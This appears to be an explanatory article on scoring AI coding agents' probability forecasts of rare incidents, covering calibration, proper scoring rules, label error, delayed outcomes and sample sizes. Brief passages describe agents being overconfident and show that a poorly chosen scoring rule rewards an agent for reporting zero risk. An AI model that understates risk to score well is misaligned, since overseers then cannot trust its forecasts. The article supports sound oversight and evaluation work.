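# Measuring the calibration of agent predictions about rare failures

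## What it means for a failure forecast to be calibrated

A failure forecast is a probability, stated by an agent before anyone knows the outcome, that a given action will lead to a defined failure within a defined time. Agents here are AI systems that use tools to do things like edit code, alter databases or change the settings of running systems. Most of the vocabulary and mathematics comes from meteorologists and medical statisticians, who have scored probability forecasts for decades. AI researchers now apply the same measures to coding agents. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents for probabilities of success, rather than failure, and found that their estimates were much too high.

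As a running example, suppose a company lets a coding agent write changes to its software. For each change merged into the shared code, the agent gives the probability that the change will cause an incident within 14 days. An incident is a disruption bad enough that an engineer has to step in. Incidents after the 14-day horizon do not count. The company merges 10,000 of these changes a year, and 100 of them cause an incident. The base rate, which is the share of all scored actions that are followed by the failure, is therefore 1%.

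### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If an agent gives each of a set of changes a 2% chance of failing, about 2% of them should fail. Analysts usually show calibration in a reliability diagram, which plots the observed frequency of failure against the forecast. Points on the diagonal show agreement, points above it show that failures were more frequent than the agent forecast, and points below it show that they were less frequent. Agents rarely repeat the same number, so analysts group similar forecasts into bins and plot one point per bin. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, advises placing each point at the bin's mean forecast rather than its midpoint. The choice of bins can change the diagram considerably.

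Agreement between a stated probability and the observed failure rate can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the agent gives 1,000 changes a 2% chance of failure and 20 of them fail, all among the 500 that alter a database. The other 500 only edit documentation. The 2% matches the failure rate for the whole group, but it is too low for the database changes, which fail 4% of the time, and too high for the documentation edits, which never fail. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, reserve the term "strong calibration" for forecasts that match the observed frequency for every combination of known characteristics, and consider it practically unachievable. People normally check the weaker agreement at each stated probability, and "calibration" has that meaning below.

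Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to actions that fail than to actions that do not. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen action that failed had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen action that did not, with ties counting as half. An agent that cannot tell the two apart gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. AUROC depends only on how the forecasts are ranked, so dividing them all by 100 would leave it unchanged even though the forecasts would then be far too low. An agent can therefore have good discrimination and bad calibration, or the reverse.

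### Three scores on six forecasts

This example uses six changes, one of which caused an incident, and the forecasts are invented. The forecast for change $i$ is $p_i$, and the outcome $y_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

| Change | Forecast $p_i$ | Outcome $y_i$ | Squared difference | Negative log of the probability given to what happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
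| B | 1% | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| C | 2% | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.020 |
| D | 5% | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.051 |
| E | 20% | 0 | 0.0400 | 0.223 |
| F | 40% | 1 | 0.3600 | 0.916 |

The expected calibration error, or ECE, puts the reliability diagram into one number. It is the average gap between mean forecast and observed frequency over the bins, weighted by the size of each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{y}_b - \bar{p}_b\right|$$

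Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $n_b$ is the number in bin $b$, $\bar{p}_b$ is their mean, and $\bar{y}_b$ is the share of the corresponding changes that failed. Suppose one bin holds forecasts below 10% and the other holds those above. Changes A to D fall in the lower bin, with a mean forecast of 2.25% and no failures, a gap of 0.0225. Changes E and F fall in the upper bin, with a mean forecast of 30% and one failure in two, a gap of 0.20. The ECE is $\frac{4}{6}(0.0225) + \frac{2}{6}(0.20) = 0.082$.

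The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

The fourth column adds up to 0.4031, and a sixth of that is 0.067. A lower score is better, and 0 is perfect. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) adds the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice those of the modern two-outcome form.

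The log score is the mean negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

$$\text{Log} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\left[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right]$$

The last column adds up to 1.231, which gives 0.205. The two scores differ most when forecasts are close to 0% or 100%. If the agent had given change F a forecast of 0%, the Brier score would have risen to 0.174, but the log score would have become infinite. As Lane notes, one can defend an infinite score because a forecaster should not call a possible event impossible, but it also lets a single case (or a single wrongly recorded outcome) decide the whole score.

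If the agent instead gives all six changes the same forecast, 1 in 6, which is the share that failed, the ECE drops from 0.082 to exactly 0. The Brier score worsens from 0.067 to 0.139, and the log score from 0.205 to 0.451. The ECE is now perfect even though the forecasts no longer distinguish the dangerous change from the others.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating their true beliefs, and strictly proper if any other forecast has a worse expected score. The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper, so they discourage forecasters from misstating their beliefs. Brier was concerned that weather forecasters were learning to state whatever would score well instead of what they expected.

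Checking the property takes one line for the Brier score. Suppose the agent believes that the risk is $q$ and states $p$. Its expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The term $q(1-q)$ does not depend on what the agent states, and $(p-q)^2$ is zero only when $p=q$. For the log score, the expected penalty is $-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$, and setting its derivative to zero again gives $p=q$.

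Some natural-looking scoring rules are not strictly proper, and the problem is severe when failures are rare. With the mean absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the expected penalty is $q(1-p) + (1-q)p$, which for any $q$ below one half is smallest at $p=0$. An agent that believes a change carries a 4% risk expects a penalty of 0.077 if it reports 4% and 0.040 if it reports 0%. Over a year of merged changes, it would minimize its expected penalty by reporting no risk on nearly all of them. Simple misclassification error, which counts only whether the forecast fell on the correct side of 50%, is proper but not strictly proper, as Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) point out in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*. Under this rule, an agent that believes the risk is 4% expects the same penalty whether it reports 0.01%, 4% or 45%.

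### Calibrated and useless

The table compares four agents that the company might use to forecast failures among the 10,000 changes. The first gives every change a 1% chance of failure, and the second gives every change 0%. The third gives 4% to 2,000 changes, of which 80 fail, and 0.25% to the other 8,000, of which 20 fail. The fourth sorts the changes into the same two groups but overstates the risk, giving them 20% and 1%. "Accuracy" is the share of correct calls if a forecast above 50% counts as "will fail" and anything lower as "will not".

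| Agent | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 99% | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.056 | 0.50 |
| Always 0% | 99% | 0.010 | 0.0100 | infinite | 0.50 |
| Sorts, 4% or 0.25% | 99% | 0 | 0.0097 | 0.048 | 0.80 |
| Sorts, 20% or 1% | 99% | 0.038 | 0.0148 | 0.073 | 0.80 |

Suppose the company has enough engineers to review 2,000 changes a year. With the agent that always says 1%, they may as well choose changes at random, and can expect to review 20 of the 100 that will cause an incident. With either of the sorting agents, they review 80. Yet the constant agent is perfectly calibrated. The company can use its forecasts to estimate how many incidents to expect in a year, which has some use for staffing, but not to decide which changes to review.

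Brier already wrote that a good match between forecast and observed probabilities is not enough to show how useful the forecasts are. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives the example of a town where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, another says 50% every day, and both are calibrated. The paper also draws on a 1998 theorem by Foster and Vohra, which shows that a forecaster who knows nothing about weather can follow a procedure that guarantees calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does. A calibration test alone therefore cannot identify an expert.

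The Brier score splits into a calibration part and a refinement part. The calibration part is the average squared distance between each stated probability and the frequency observed at that probability. The refinement part is the variance in outcomes that remains among cases with the same forecast, and it shrinks as the forecaster sorts cases into more uniform groups. For the agent that says 20% or 1%, the two parts are 0.0052 and 0.0097, which add up to its score of 0.0148 after rounding. Relabelling its forecasts as 4% and 0.25% would remove the calibration part and leave the refinement part unchanged. Relabelling can't help the agent that always says 1%, because it has only one group. A miscalibrated agent that sorts cases well is therefore the better one to start from, even though its current Brier score is the worst of the four. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that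 the same split holds for every proper scoring rule.

The scores in the Brier column differ very little. Sorting that quadruples the number of dangerous changes under review improves the score from 0.0099 to 0.0097, because a forecast of 4% for a change that fails is still far from 1, and the squared difference falls only from 0.98 to 0.92. The same sorting improves the log score by 15%.

### Finley's tornadoes

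The accuracy column does not distinguish the four agents at all, and this too has a history. In 1884 Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in tornado forecasting. From March to May of that year Finley had declared conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States either favourable or unfavourable to tornadoes, usually for eight hours at a time. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results:

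| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that always predicting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. This effect is now called the accuracy paradox. When an event is rare, correct predictions that it won't happen dominate the accuracy score, and predicting the event usually lowers a forecaster's accuracy.

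Finley's forecasts did show skill. A forecaster who issued 100 tornado warnings at random would be expected to get fewer than two hits, and Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, calculate that Finley's 28 is a little over 15 times the chance figure. A proper score also shows skill once the forecasts are converted to probabilities. If "tornado" is read as 28% and "no tornado" as 0.85%, the frequencies that followed each forecast, the Brier score is 0.0153, which is better than the 0.0182 for a permanent "no tornado" read as 0%. Setting these probabilities in hindsight favors Finley somewhat, but a constant forecast of the true base rate has the same advantage and only reaches 0.0179.

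### Why one case settles so little

Coding agents often state their forecasts in words, such as "this will not break anything." Taken literally, that is a forecast of 0%, which a single incident would refute, but hardly anyone means it literally. Two weeks without an incident would not confirm the forecast, because at a base rate of 1%, a randomly chosen change will pass 99 times in 100. A forecast of 2% is even harder to judge from one outcome, because if the change fails, the agent may have been right about the risk and unlucky. Even 50 changes that each have a true risk of 2%, and that fail independently, will produce no incident in about 36% of cases.

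The company can collect every change about which the agent said "this will not break anything" and count how many caused an incident. If 12 out of 1,000 did, the phrase has meant a risk of about 1.2%, slightly worse than the average change, and the engineers can read it that way from then on. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts and their outcomes, and the set has to be large enough to contain failures.

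That condition is demanding when the base rate is 1%. The company sees about eight incidents in its first month and a hundred in a year, spread over every kind of change and every level of stated risk, so it is unclear how much it can learn about its agent from them. Ebert and Milne observe that missing a severe event is usually much more serious than a false alarm. For the company, one missed incident may do more harm than dozens of needless reviews. The Brier score, as defined above, doesn't account for this difference, which leaves open whether it should and how.

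## Recording forecasts and outcomes so that they can be scored

The company has only about a hundred incidents a year to learn from, so it needs to avoid losing many of them or recording many that never happened. It should also settle its definitions before the agent makes the first forecast, because anyone who picks them afterwards can pick the ones that make the forecasts look good.

### The failure, the unit and the horizon

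A definition of failure should be precise enough that two engineers would agree on whether an event counts. Meta, for example, declares a "site event" when a product's core function breaks with no workaround, when many customers report the same critical issue, or when there is a serious problem with privacy, security, pricing or billing. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali et al., 2024) counts 305 code changes that caused a site event among about 181,000, a base rate of 0.17%. Amazon Prime Video counts a change as a failure if engineers name it as the cause in a mandatory review after an incident. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas et al., 2026) puts the rate there at about 5%. The two companies' systems also differ, so their definitions may not explain the whole thirtyfold gap. A forecast of 1% would be alarming at Meta, where it is about six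 times the base rate, but reassuring at Prime Video.

The unit is whatever the agent attaches its forecast to, such as a single tool call (one command or query), a finished change, or an episode (the agent's whole run at a task). The same belief gives very different numbers depending on the unit. If each tool call has an independent 0.05% risk, an episode of 40 calls has a risk of about 2%. A tool call is a sensible unit when the damage is immediate, as when an agent deletes a table. For incidents that surface days later, the merged change is easier to work with, because engineers investigating an incident usually look for a change that caused it.

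The horizon is harder to choose, because software defects can stay hidden for years. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) cites earlier research by Cabral, Minku and colleagues, who found that defects were discovered between one day and over 11 years after the change that caused them, with median delays typically near or below 90 days. Incidents probably surface faster than ordinary bugs because they disrupt a service, but the company should check its own history before relying on 14 days. A longer horizon catches more failures, but it delays the score and makes causes harder to trace, since engineers will have merged many other changes in the meantime.

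### Eliciting and storing the forecast

At a base rate of 1%, most of the useful differences between forecasts lie below 1%, and an agent that answers in whole percentages can't express them. Suppose 5,000 changes each carry a risk of 0.1% and another 5,000 a risk of 0.9%. The riskier half will produce about 45 of the 50 expected incidents. If the agent avoids saying 0% and gives every change 1%, its forecasts no longer separate the two groups, and they imply 100 incidents instead of 50. If it rounds 0.1% down to 0%, one incident among those changes makes its log score infinite. A simple remedy is to ask how many out of 10,000 changes like this one would cause an incident within 14 days, so that the agent can answer 10 or 90.

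Finer units don't guarantee that the agent uses them well. Abreu and colleagues chose not to prompt a language model for a numerical risk score because they considered such scores unreliable and likely to be inconsistent from one change to the next. They instead trained the model to output 0 or 1 and took the probability it assigned to each. These probabilities are fine-grained, but they are not automatically usable as failure forecasts, because the team had resampled the training data until one change in six was a failure to help the model learn. A model trained on that mixture will tend to give probabilities suited to a base rate of 17%, about a hundred times the real one. This doesn't matter for ranking changes, which is all Meta needed, but anyone checking calibration has to adjust the probabilities to the real base rate first.

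Before merging a change, the company should write the agent's forecast to a log that the agent can't edit. It should never replace the logged number with one from a newer model. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) likewise pairs each late outcome with the score the model gave when it made the prediction. The log also has to identify the exact version of the change that the forecast covers. If the agent states a risk of 5%, fixes the problem it was worried about and then submits the change, the 5% applies to the earlier version, which was never merged.

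### Tracing incidents to changes

When an incident occurs, someone has to decide which change caused it. The classic automated method is SZZ, named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. It takes the lines deleted by the bug fix and finds the change that last modified them. This fails when the fix only adds lines, such as a missing input check, and it identifies the wrong change when the deleted lines had nothing to do with the bug.

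*LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (Risse and Böhme, 2026) tested SZZ on 200 fixes from the Linux kernel, whose developers record which change introduced each bug. On average, 49% of the changes that SZZ picked had introduced the bug, and it found 60% of all the bug-introducing changes. The paper's own method, in which an AI agent searches the history of the affected files, reached 78% and 76%. It did slightly better on 100 fixes published after the underlying model's training data ended, so the model had not simply memorized the answers.

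Even identifying which code changes fixed security holes is uncertain. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One Strategy Does Not Fit All*, compared automated ways of doing this for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Two methods that used the same information agreed on only 16 fixes, while 113 appeared only in one method's results and 145 only in the other's.

Companies with serious incident reviews can attribute failures to changes more reliably. At Meta, experts identify the trigger of every site event. For a smaller dataset of the exact lines at fault, described in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026), one engineer, typically the change's author, marked the lines and three others checked them. Liu, Jabre and colleagues still warn that the experts may be wrong. At Prime Video, domain experts verified the links between incident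 reports and changes, but Kurup and colleagues note that not every faulty change leads to a report. A company that keeps only its confident attributions should mark the doubtful cases "unknown", because recording them as "no failure" would count real failures as successes.

### Label error at a base rate of 1%

Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 changes really cause an incident. The company's engineers miss 20% of these and wrongly blame 0.5% of the 9,900 harmless changes. They record 80 real failures and about 50 false ones, so 38% of the 130 recorded failures are false. The share is this high, even with an error rate of only 0.5%, because there are 99 harmless changes for every harmful one. If a quarter of all changes failed, less than 2% of the recorded failures would be false at the same error rates.

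If SZZ performed on the company's incidents as it did on the Linux fixes, it would find 60 of the 100 changes that caused incidents and wrongly flag roughly 62 harmless ones, about 0.6% of all harmless changes, so the example is not pessimistic.

A perfectly calibrated agent now looks too optimistic, because its forecasts add up to 100 and the company has recorded 130. The distortion is also uneven. Take the earlier agent that correctly sorts the changes into a 4% group and a 0.25% group:

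| Forecast | Changes | True failures | Recorded failures | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2,000 | 80 | 74 | 3.7% |
| 0.25% | 8,000 | 20 | 56 | 0.70% |

The recorded failure rate is slightly too low for the risky group and nearly three times too high for the safe group. Most wrongly attributed failures are assigned to safe changes because there are so many of them, which makes the agent's lowest-risk forecasts look the worst calibrated.

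If the engineers find a share $s$ of real failures and wrongly blame a share $f$ of harmless changes, the recorded rate $r$ and the true rate $\pi$ are related by

$$r = s\pi + f(1-\pi), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi = \frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

With $r = 1.295\%$, $s = 80\%$ and $f = 0.5\%$, this gives the true 1%. But the estimate is sensitive to small errors in $f$. If the company believes that $f$ is 0.6%, it will estimate 0.88%, and if it believes 0.4%, it will estimate 1.12%. The correction also assumes that errors are equally likely for every kind of change. *Noisy Label Learning for Security Defects* (2022) casts doubt on that assumption for security flaws in Firefox, where the errors were mostly missed flaws and did not appear to be random, so a fixed correction of this kind was unlikely to work.

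Checking by hand is better where it is practical. Experts can re-examine all 130 changes blamed for failures and correct the labels of the 50 that were harmless. The 20 missed failures are much harder to find among the 9,870 changes labelled harmless, so it is more efficient to start from the list of incidents and look for those with no convincing cause.

### Late failures and censoring

Now suppose the agent forecasts whether a change will *ever* cause an incident, and half of all such incidents occur after the 14-day horizon. The agent correctly gives 2% to each of 10,000 changes, and 200 eventually cause incidents. The company stops counting after 14 days and records only 100, so the agent's forecasts look twice as high as they should be, even though they were correct for the question it was answering. The simplest fix is to state the horizon in the question and count incidents over the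 same period.

If the company merged a change five days ago and no failure has followed, the outcome so far is "not yet". Statisticians call such an outcome censored, because observation stopped before the event had its full chance to occur. Online advertisers have the same problem with purchases that follow a click. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (2020) explains that a click counts as a negative if the purchase it leads to has not happened yet.

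If the company scores each record as soon as its outcome is certain, failures will be overrepresented. A failure becomes certain on the day it happens, but a success only on day 14, so after one week every record the company could score would be a failure. Prati and de Faria found that their method only partly corrected for late outcomes when the delay depended on the outcome in this way. The company can avoid the bias by scoring changes in weekly batches, once the horizon has passed for every change merged that week.

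Survival analysis, which medical statisticians developed for patients who leave a study early, makes it possible to use the recent changes as well. Suppose the company has watched 2,000 changes for a week, and 1,000 of them for a second week. Twelve of the 2,000 fail in the first week, six from each half. Of the 994 older changes that survive it, four fail in the second week. Dividing all 16 failures by 2,000 gives 0.8%, which is too low, since half of the changes have not yet had a second week in which to fail. The Kaplan–Meier estimator multiplies the chances of surviving each period:

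$$1 - \left(1-\frac{12}{2000}\right)\left(1-\frac{4}{994}\right) = 1.0\%$$

To check calibration, the company makes this calculation separately for each group of similar forecasts and compares the result with the group's mean forecast. The method assumes that observation ends for reasons unrelated to risk. If engineers withdraw risky-looking changes after a few days, the riskiest ones leave the data early and the estimate comes out too low. The method also cannot estimate failures that occur beyond the longest observation period. To score forecasts of eventual failure, a company has to follow some changes for much longer and assume that newer changes will fail on a similar timetable.

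Time without a failure is also evidence that none will occur. Gaikwad (2026), in *Delay Complexity Dimension*, points out that a customer who has not bought anything by day 7 is less likely to buy at all. In the example above, a change that goes a week without failing has about a 0.4% risk of failing later. *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) uses the same idea and adds a second model that predicts the delay. This second model helps determine whether a case with no purchase so far should count as a negative or is too recent to use.

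### Forecasts that change outcomes

Forecasts are useful only if someone acts on them, but acting on them can change the outcomes used to score them. Meta blocks changes above a risk threshold until the developer modifies them, waits out the restricted period or obtains an exception. If Meta's engineers review 2,000 changes that the agent gave a 4% chance of failure, and repair 60 of the 80 that would have failed, only 20 incidents follow. The observed rate is then 1%, and the agent looks four times too pessimistic because the engineers acted on its warnings. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) argues similarly that a medical model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is not useful for treatment decisions. If the doctors had used its forecasts to improve outcomes, the observed frequencies would have moved away from the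 forecasts.

The agent should therefore forecast what would happen if the company merged the change as it stands. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) recommends predicting counterfactual outcomes like this one wherever predictions influence what they predict. But the company never sees this outcome for a change it has blocked or repaired, which researchers call the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, illustrates it with a lender who learns whether approved borrowers repay but not whether rejected applicants would have. Without further assumptions, the lender can only calculate bounds, by supposing first that all of the unseen cases went well and then that all went badly. Such bounds are nearly useless when failures are rare. If the company blocks 2,000 changes and sees 20 incidents among the other 8,000,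 the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 20.2%.

The cleanest remedy is a period of "shadow mode", in which the agent makes forecasts but nobody acts on them. Kurup and colleagues plan to use this at Prime Video. The company then sees every outcome under its ordinary procedures, but it also suffers incidents that it could have prevented.

Once the warnings are in use, the company can release a random share of the changes that it would otherwise stop. If it releases 10% of the 2,000, it can expect about 8 incidents among 200 changes. Each released change stands for ten, which gives an estimate of 80. The selection must be random, and engineers must not handle the released changes with extra care. The company should do this only where a failure would be harmless, for example in an internal tool that it can restore in seconds. The estimate covers only changes of that kind, and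 may not hold for the payment system.

For riskier changes, a staged rollout exposes a small share of users or servers first and stops at the first sign of trouble. This limits the damage but relies on the fault appearing at small scale. A change that fails only under full load will look safe if the company halts the rollout early for another reason. Replaying the change in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, harms nobody, but the result is informative only if the copy reproduces the conditions that cause real incidents. The company can test this by replaying past changes with known outcomes. If the sandbox reproduces 15 of 20 known incidents, it misses about a quarter of failures, and the correction for label error above applies.

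The random release is a special case of weighting by the probability of observation. Let $o_i$ be 1 if the company saw the outcome of change $i$ and 0 if it did not, and let $w_i$ be the probability that it would see it. An estimate of the Brier score for all $N$ changes is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{o_i}{w_i}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Changes that the company always releases have $w_i = 1$, and those in the 10% lottery have $w_i = 0.1$. (Similar weights serve for samples that deliberately contain extra failures.)

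Without a lottery, the company has to estimate $w_i$ from past decisions, which requires stronger assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two standard ones. Among cases with the same recorded characteristics, the decision to release must be unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of case must have a real chance of release. The first assumption is doubtful for software. Suppose the engineers review the 2,000 warned-about changes and release 200 that they recognize as safe, and two of those fail. Weighting each released change by ten gives an estimate of 20 failures when the true number is 80. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that adjusting for the recorded characteristics cannot correct this error if the engineers relied on unrecorded knowledge. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and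 Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard adjustments often fail even when nothing relevant is missing from the records. For instance, if engineers always block changes to the payment database, those changes have no outcomes to weight.

Filling in missing outcomes with estimates is risky. Prati and de Faria substitute a model's calibrated probabilities, which is reasonable for tracking other measures but close to circular for measuring calibration. They acknowledge that their correction can't be validated among blocked cases if nobody ever observes any of those outcomes. Expert judgement is more independent. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses clinicians' guesses about patients whose natural recovery nobody could observe. An engineer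 who blocks a change could similarly record whether they think it would have caused an incident, ideally without having seen the agent's forecast.

A small lottery is more useful than an elaborate adjustment because the company knows the exact release probabilities, as long as it records them at the time.

### The fields each record needs

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Action | Unit (tool call, change or episode) and an identifier for the exact version |
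| Question | Failure definition, horizon, and the condition "if merged as it stands" |
| Forecast | The probability exactly as the agent stated it, before any rounding |
| Forecaster | Model version, prompt, and the information available to the agent |
| Times | When the agent made the forecast, when the company released the change, and when observation ended |
| Precaution | None, review, repair, delay or block, and whether the person deciding had seen the forecast |
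| Probability of observation | The chance, set before the decision, that the company would release the change and see its outcome |
| Outcome | Failure, no failure, not yet known or never observable, with the time of any failure |
| Source of the outcome | Full release, staged rollout, sandbox or expert judgement |
| Attribution | Incident identifier, method of tracing, confidence, and any other changes that contributed |

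## How many failures are needed before anything can be concluded

After a year the company has outcomes for 10,000 forecasts, but only 100 of those changes failed. The number of failures limits what the company can learn far more than the number of forecasts does. The table shows this with 95% confidence intervals, calculated by a method whose intervals contain the true rate in at least 95% of repeated samples.

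| Failures | Cases | Observed rate | 95% interval | Interval as a multiple of the observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10% | 4.9% to 17.6% | 0.49 to 1.76 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 0.48% to 1.83% | 0.48 to 1.83 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.048% to 0.184% | 0.48 to 1.84 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 0.81% to 1.21% | 0.81 to 1.21 |

In the three rows with ten failures, the true rate could be anywhere from about half to nearly twice the observed rate, whether there were 100 cases or 10,000. The range is narrower only in the row with more failures. The last column matters most for rare failures, because an error of 0.1 percentage points is trivial when the risk is 10% but as large as the risk itself when the risk is 0.1%.

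### When nothing has failed

Suppose the agent gives each of 300 documentation edits a 0.1% chance of failure, and none of them causes an incident. If every edit had a true risk of $p$ and failed independently, the chance of $n$ clean edits in a row would be $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the risk at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

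Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 300 clean edits only rule out rates above 1%, so the true rate could be 0.1% or 0.9%. The company would need 3,000 clean edits to rule out rates above 0.1%. To rule out rates above 1 in 10,000, it would need 30,000, which is as many changes as it makes in three years.

With no failures in $n$ cases, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. A single failure raises it to about $4.7/n$, so ruling out rates above 1% takes around 475 cases instead of 300.

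The rule assumes that the company chose the 300 cases without looking at their outcomes, so it does not apply to a clean streak that somebody happened to notice. At a true rate of 1%, about 5% of the gaps between incidents last for 300 changes or more, so with 100 incidents a year the company should expect roughly five such streaks. An engineer who applied the rule to one of them would wrongly conclude that the agent's changes had become safer.

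### Exact intervals and smoothed rates

With a few failures, the company can calculate an exact binomial interval, also called a Clopper–Pearson interval. If $k$ of $n$ cases failed, the lower end is the rate at which $k$ or more failures would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper end is the rate at which $k$ or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. Eight incidents among the first month's 833 changes give an observed rate of 0.96% and an interval from 0.42% to 1.88%. (Because this method leaves 2.5% at each end, its upper bound after no failures is about 3.7 divided by $n$, a little above the rule of three.)

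The textbook shortcut, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, would give 0.30% to 1.62% for the same month. Both ends are too low, because the shortcut treats the uncertainty as symmetric. It performs worse with fewer failures. One failure in 300 gives a negative lower bound, and no failures give an interval of zero width, which would mean the risk is known to be exactly zero.

Sometimes the company needs a single number rather than an interval. It might want to compare the agent with a simple rule that forecasts the past failure rate for each kind of change. If none of the last 500 documentation edits failed, the rule would forecast 0%, and its log score would become infinite at the next failure. A common remedy is Jeffreys smoothing, which adds half a failure and half a success to the count:

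$$\frac{K + \tfrac{1}{2}}{N + 1}$$

Here $K$ is the number of failures among $N$ cases. For the 500 clean edits, the forecast becomes 0.1%. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues use this formula in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study of how often OpenAI's models misbehave in ChatGPT, because some kinds of misbehavior did not occur in a sample. They prefer it to Laplace smoothing, $(K+1)/(N+2)$, because it changes the data less. Laplace smoothing would give 0.2% for the 500 clean edits. With 100 failures in 10,000 cases, both methods give about 1.0%, so the choice matters only when there is very little evidence.

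Both formulas are averages over a range of plausible rates, and the Jeffreys version starts from a prior that favors rates very close to 0% or 100%. After 300 clean cases, its 95% upper bound is 0.64%, compared with 1% from the rule of three. The rule of three is the better choice for a company that wants to claim safety, because part of the evidence for that claim should not come from the prior. The company should score the agent's own forecasts as stated, without smoothing them.

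### How precisely the total can be checked

The simplest check is the observed-to-expected ratio, which is the number of failures divided by the sum of the agent's forecast probabilities. A ratio of 2 means that twice as many changes failed as the agent forecast.

If $N$ changes have an average risk of $\phi$, the number of failures has a mean of $N\phi$ and, when the risks are small, a variance of about $N\phi(1-\phi)$. Dividing the variance by the square of the mean gives the variance of the ratio's logarithm:

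$$\text{Var}\left(\ln \frac{O}{E}\right) \approx \frac{N\phi(1-\phi)}{(N\phi)^2} = \frac{1-\phi}{N\phi}$$

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley, 2026) estimates the variance of the log ratio from data as the share of cases without the event divided by the number of events. When failures are rare, that share is close to 1, so the standard error is about $1/\sqrt{k}$ for $k$ failures. The 95% interval runs from the ratio divided by $e^{1.96/\sqrt{k}}$ to the ratio multiplied by it.

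| Failures | Uncertainty factor, either way |
|---|---|
| 8 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.9 |
| 25 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.2 |
| 400 | 1.1 |

Suppose the agent's forecasts for the first month add up to 4 incidents and 8 occur. The ratio of actual to predicted incidents is 2, with an interval from 1.0 to 4.0. This interval barely excludes 1, so the agent looks too optimistic. The exact method gives 0.86 to 3.9, which includes 1. With so few failures, the choice of formula can change the conclusion, so the company should wait for more data.

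These intervals treat the agent as fixed. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley argue that a prediction model is one of many that the same development process could have produced, and that a validation study should also include this uncertainty. In their case study, this uncertainty accounted for 12% of the total variance in the Brier score and 78% in the calibration slope, a measure of whether forecasts are too extreme. A company that replaces its agent's underlying model every few months has a related problem, because most of the hundred failures in its log may have come from a model it no longer uses.

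### Telling 2% from 1%

The company may also want to know whether it would notice a wrong forecast. Suppose the agent gives 1% to a group of changes whose true risk is 2%. Statisticians plan for this with a power calculation. The company first limits the chance of accusing a correct agent, here to 5%, and then finds the number of cases that gives it a good chance, here 80%, of catching the wrong one. For a stated risk of $p_0$ and a true risk of $p_1$, the usual approximation is

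$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

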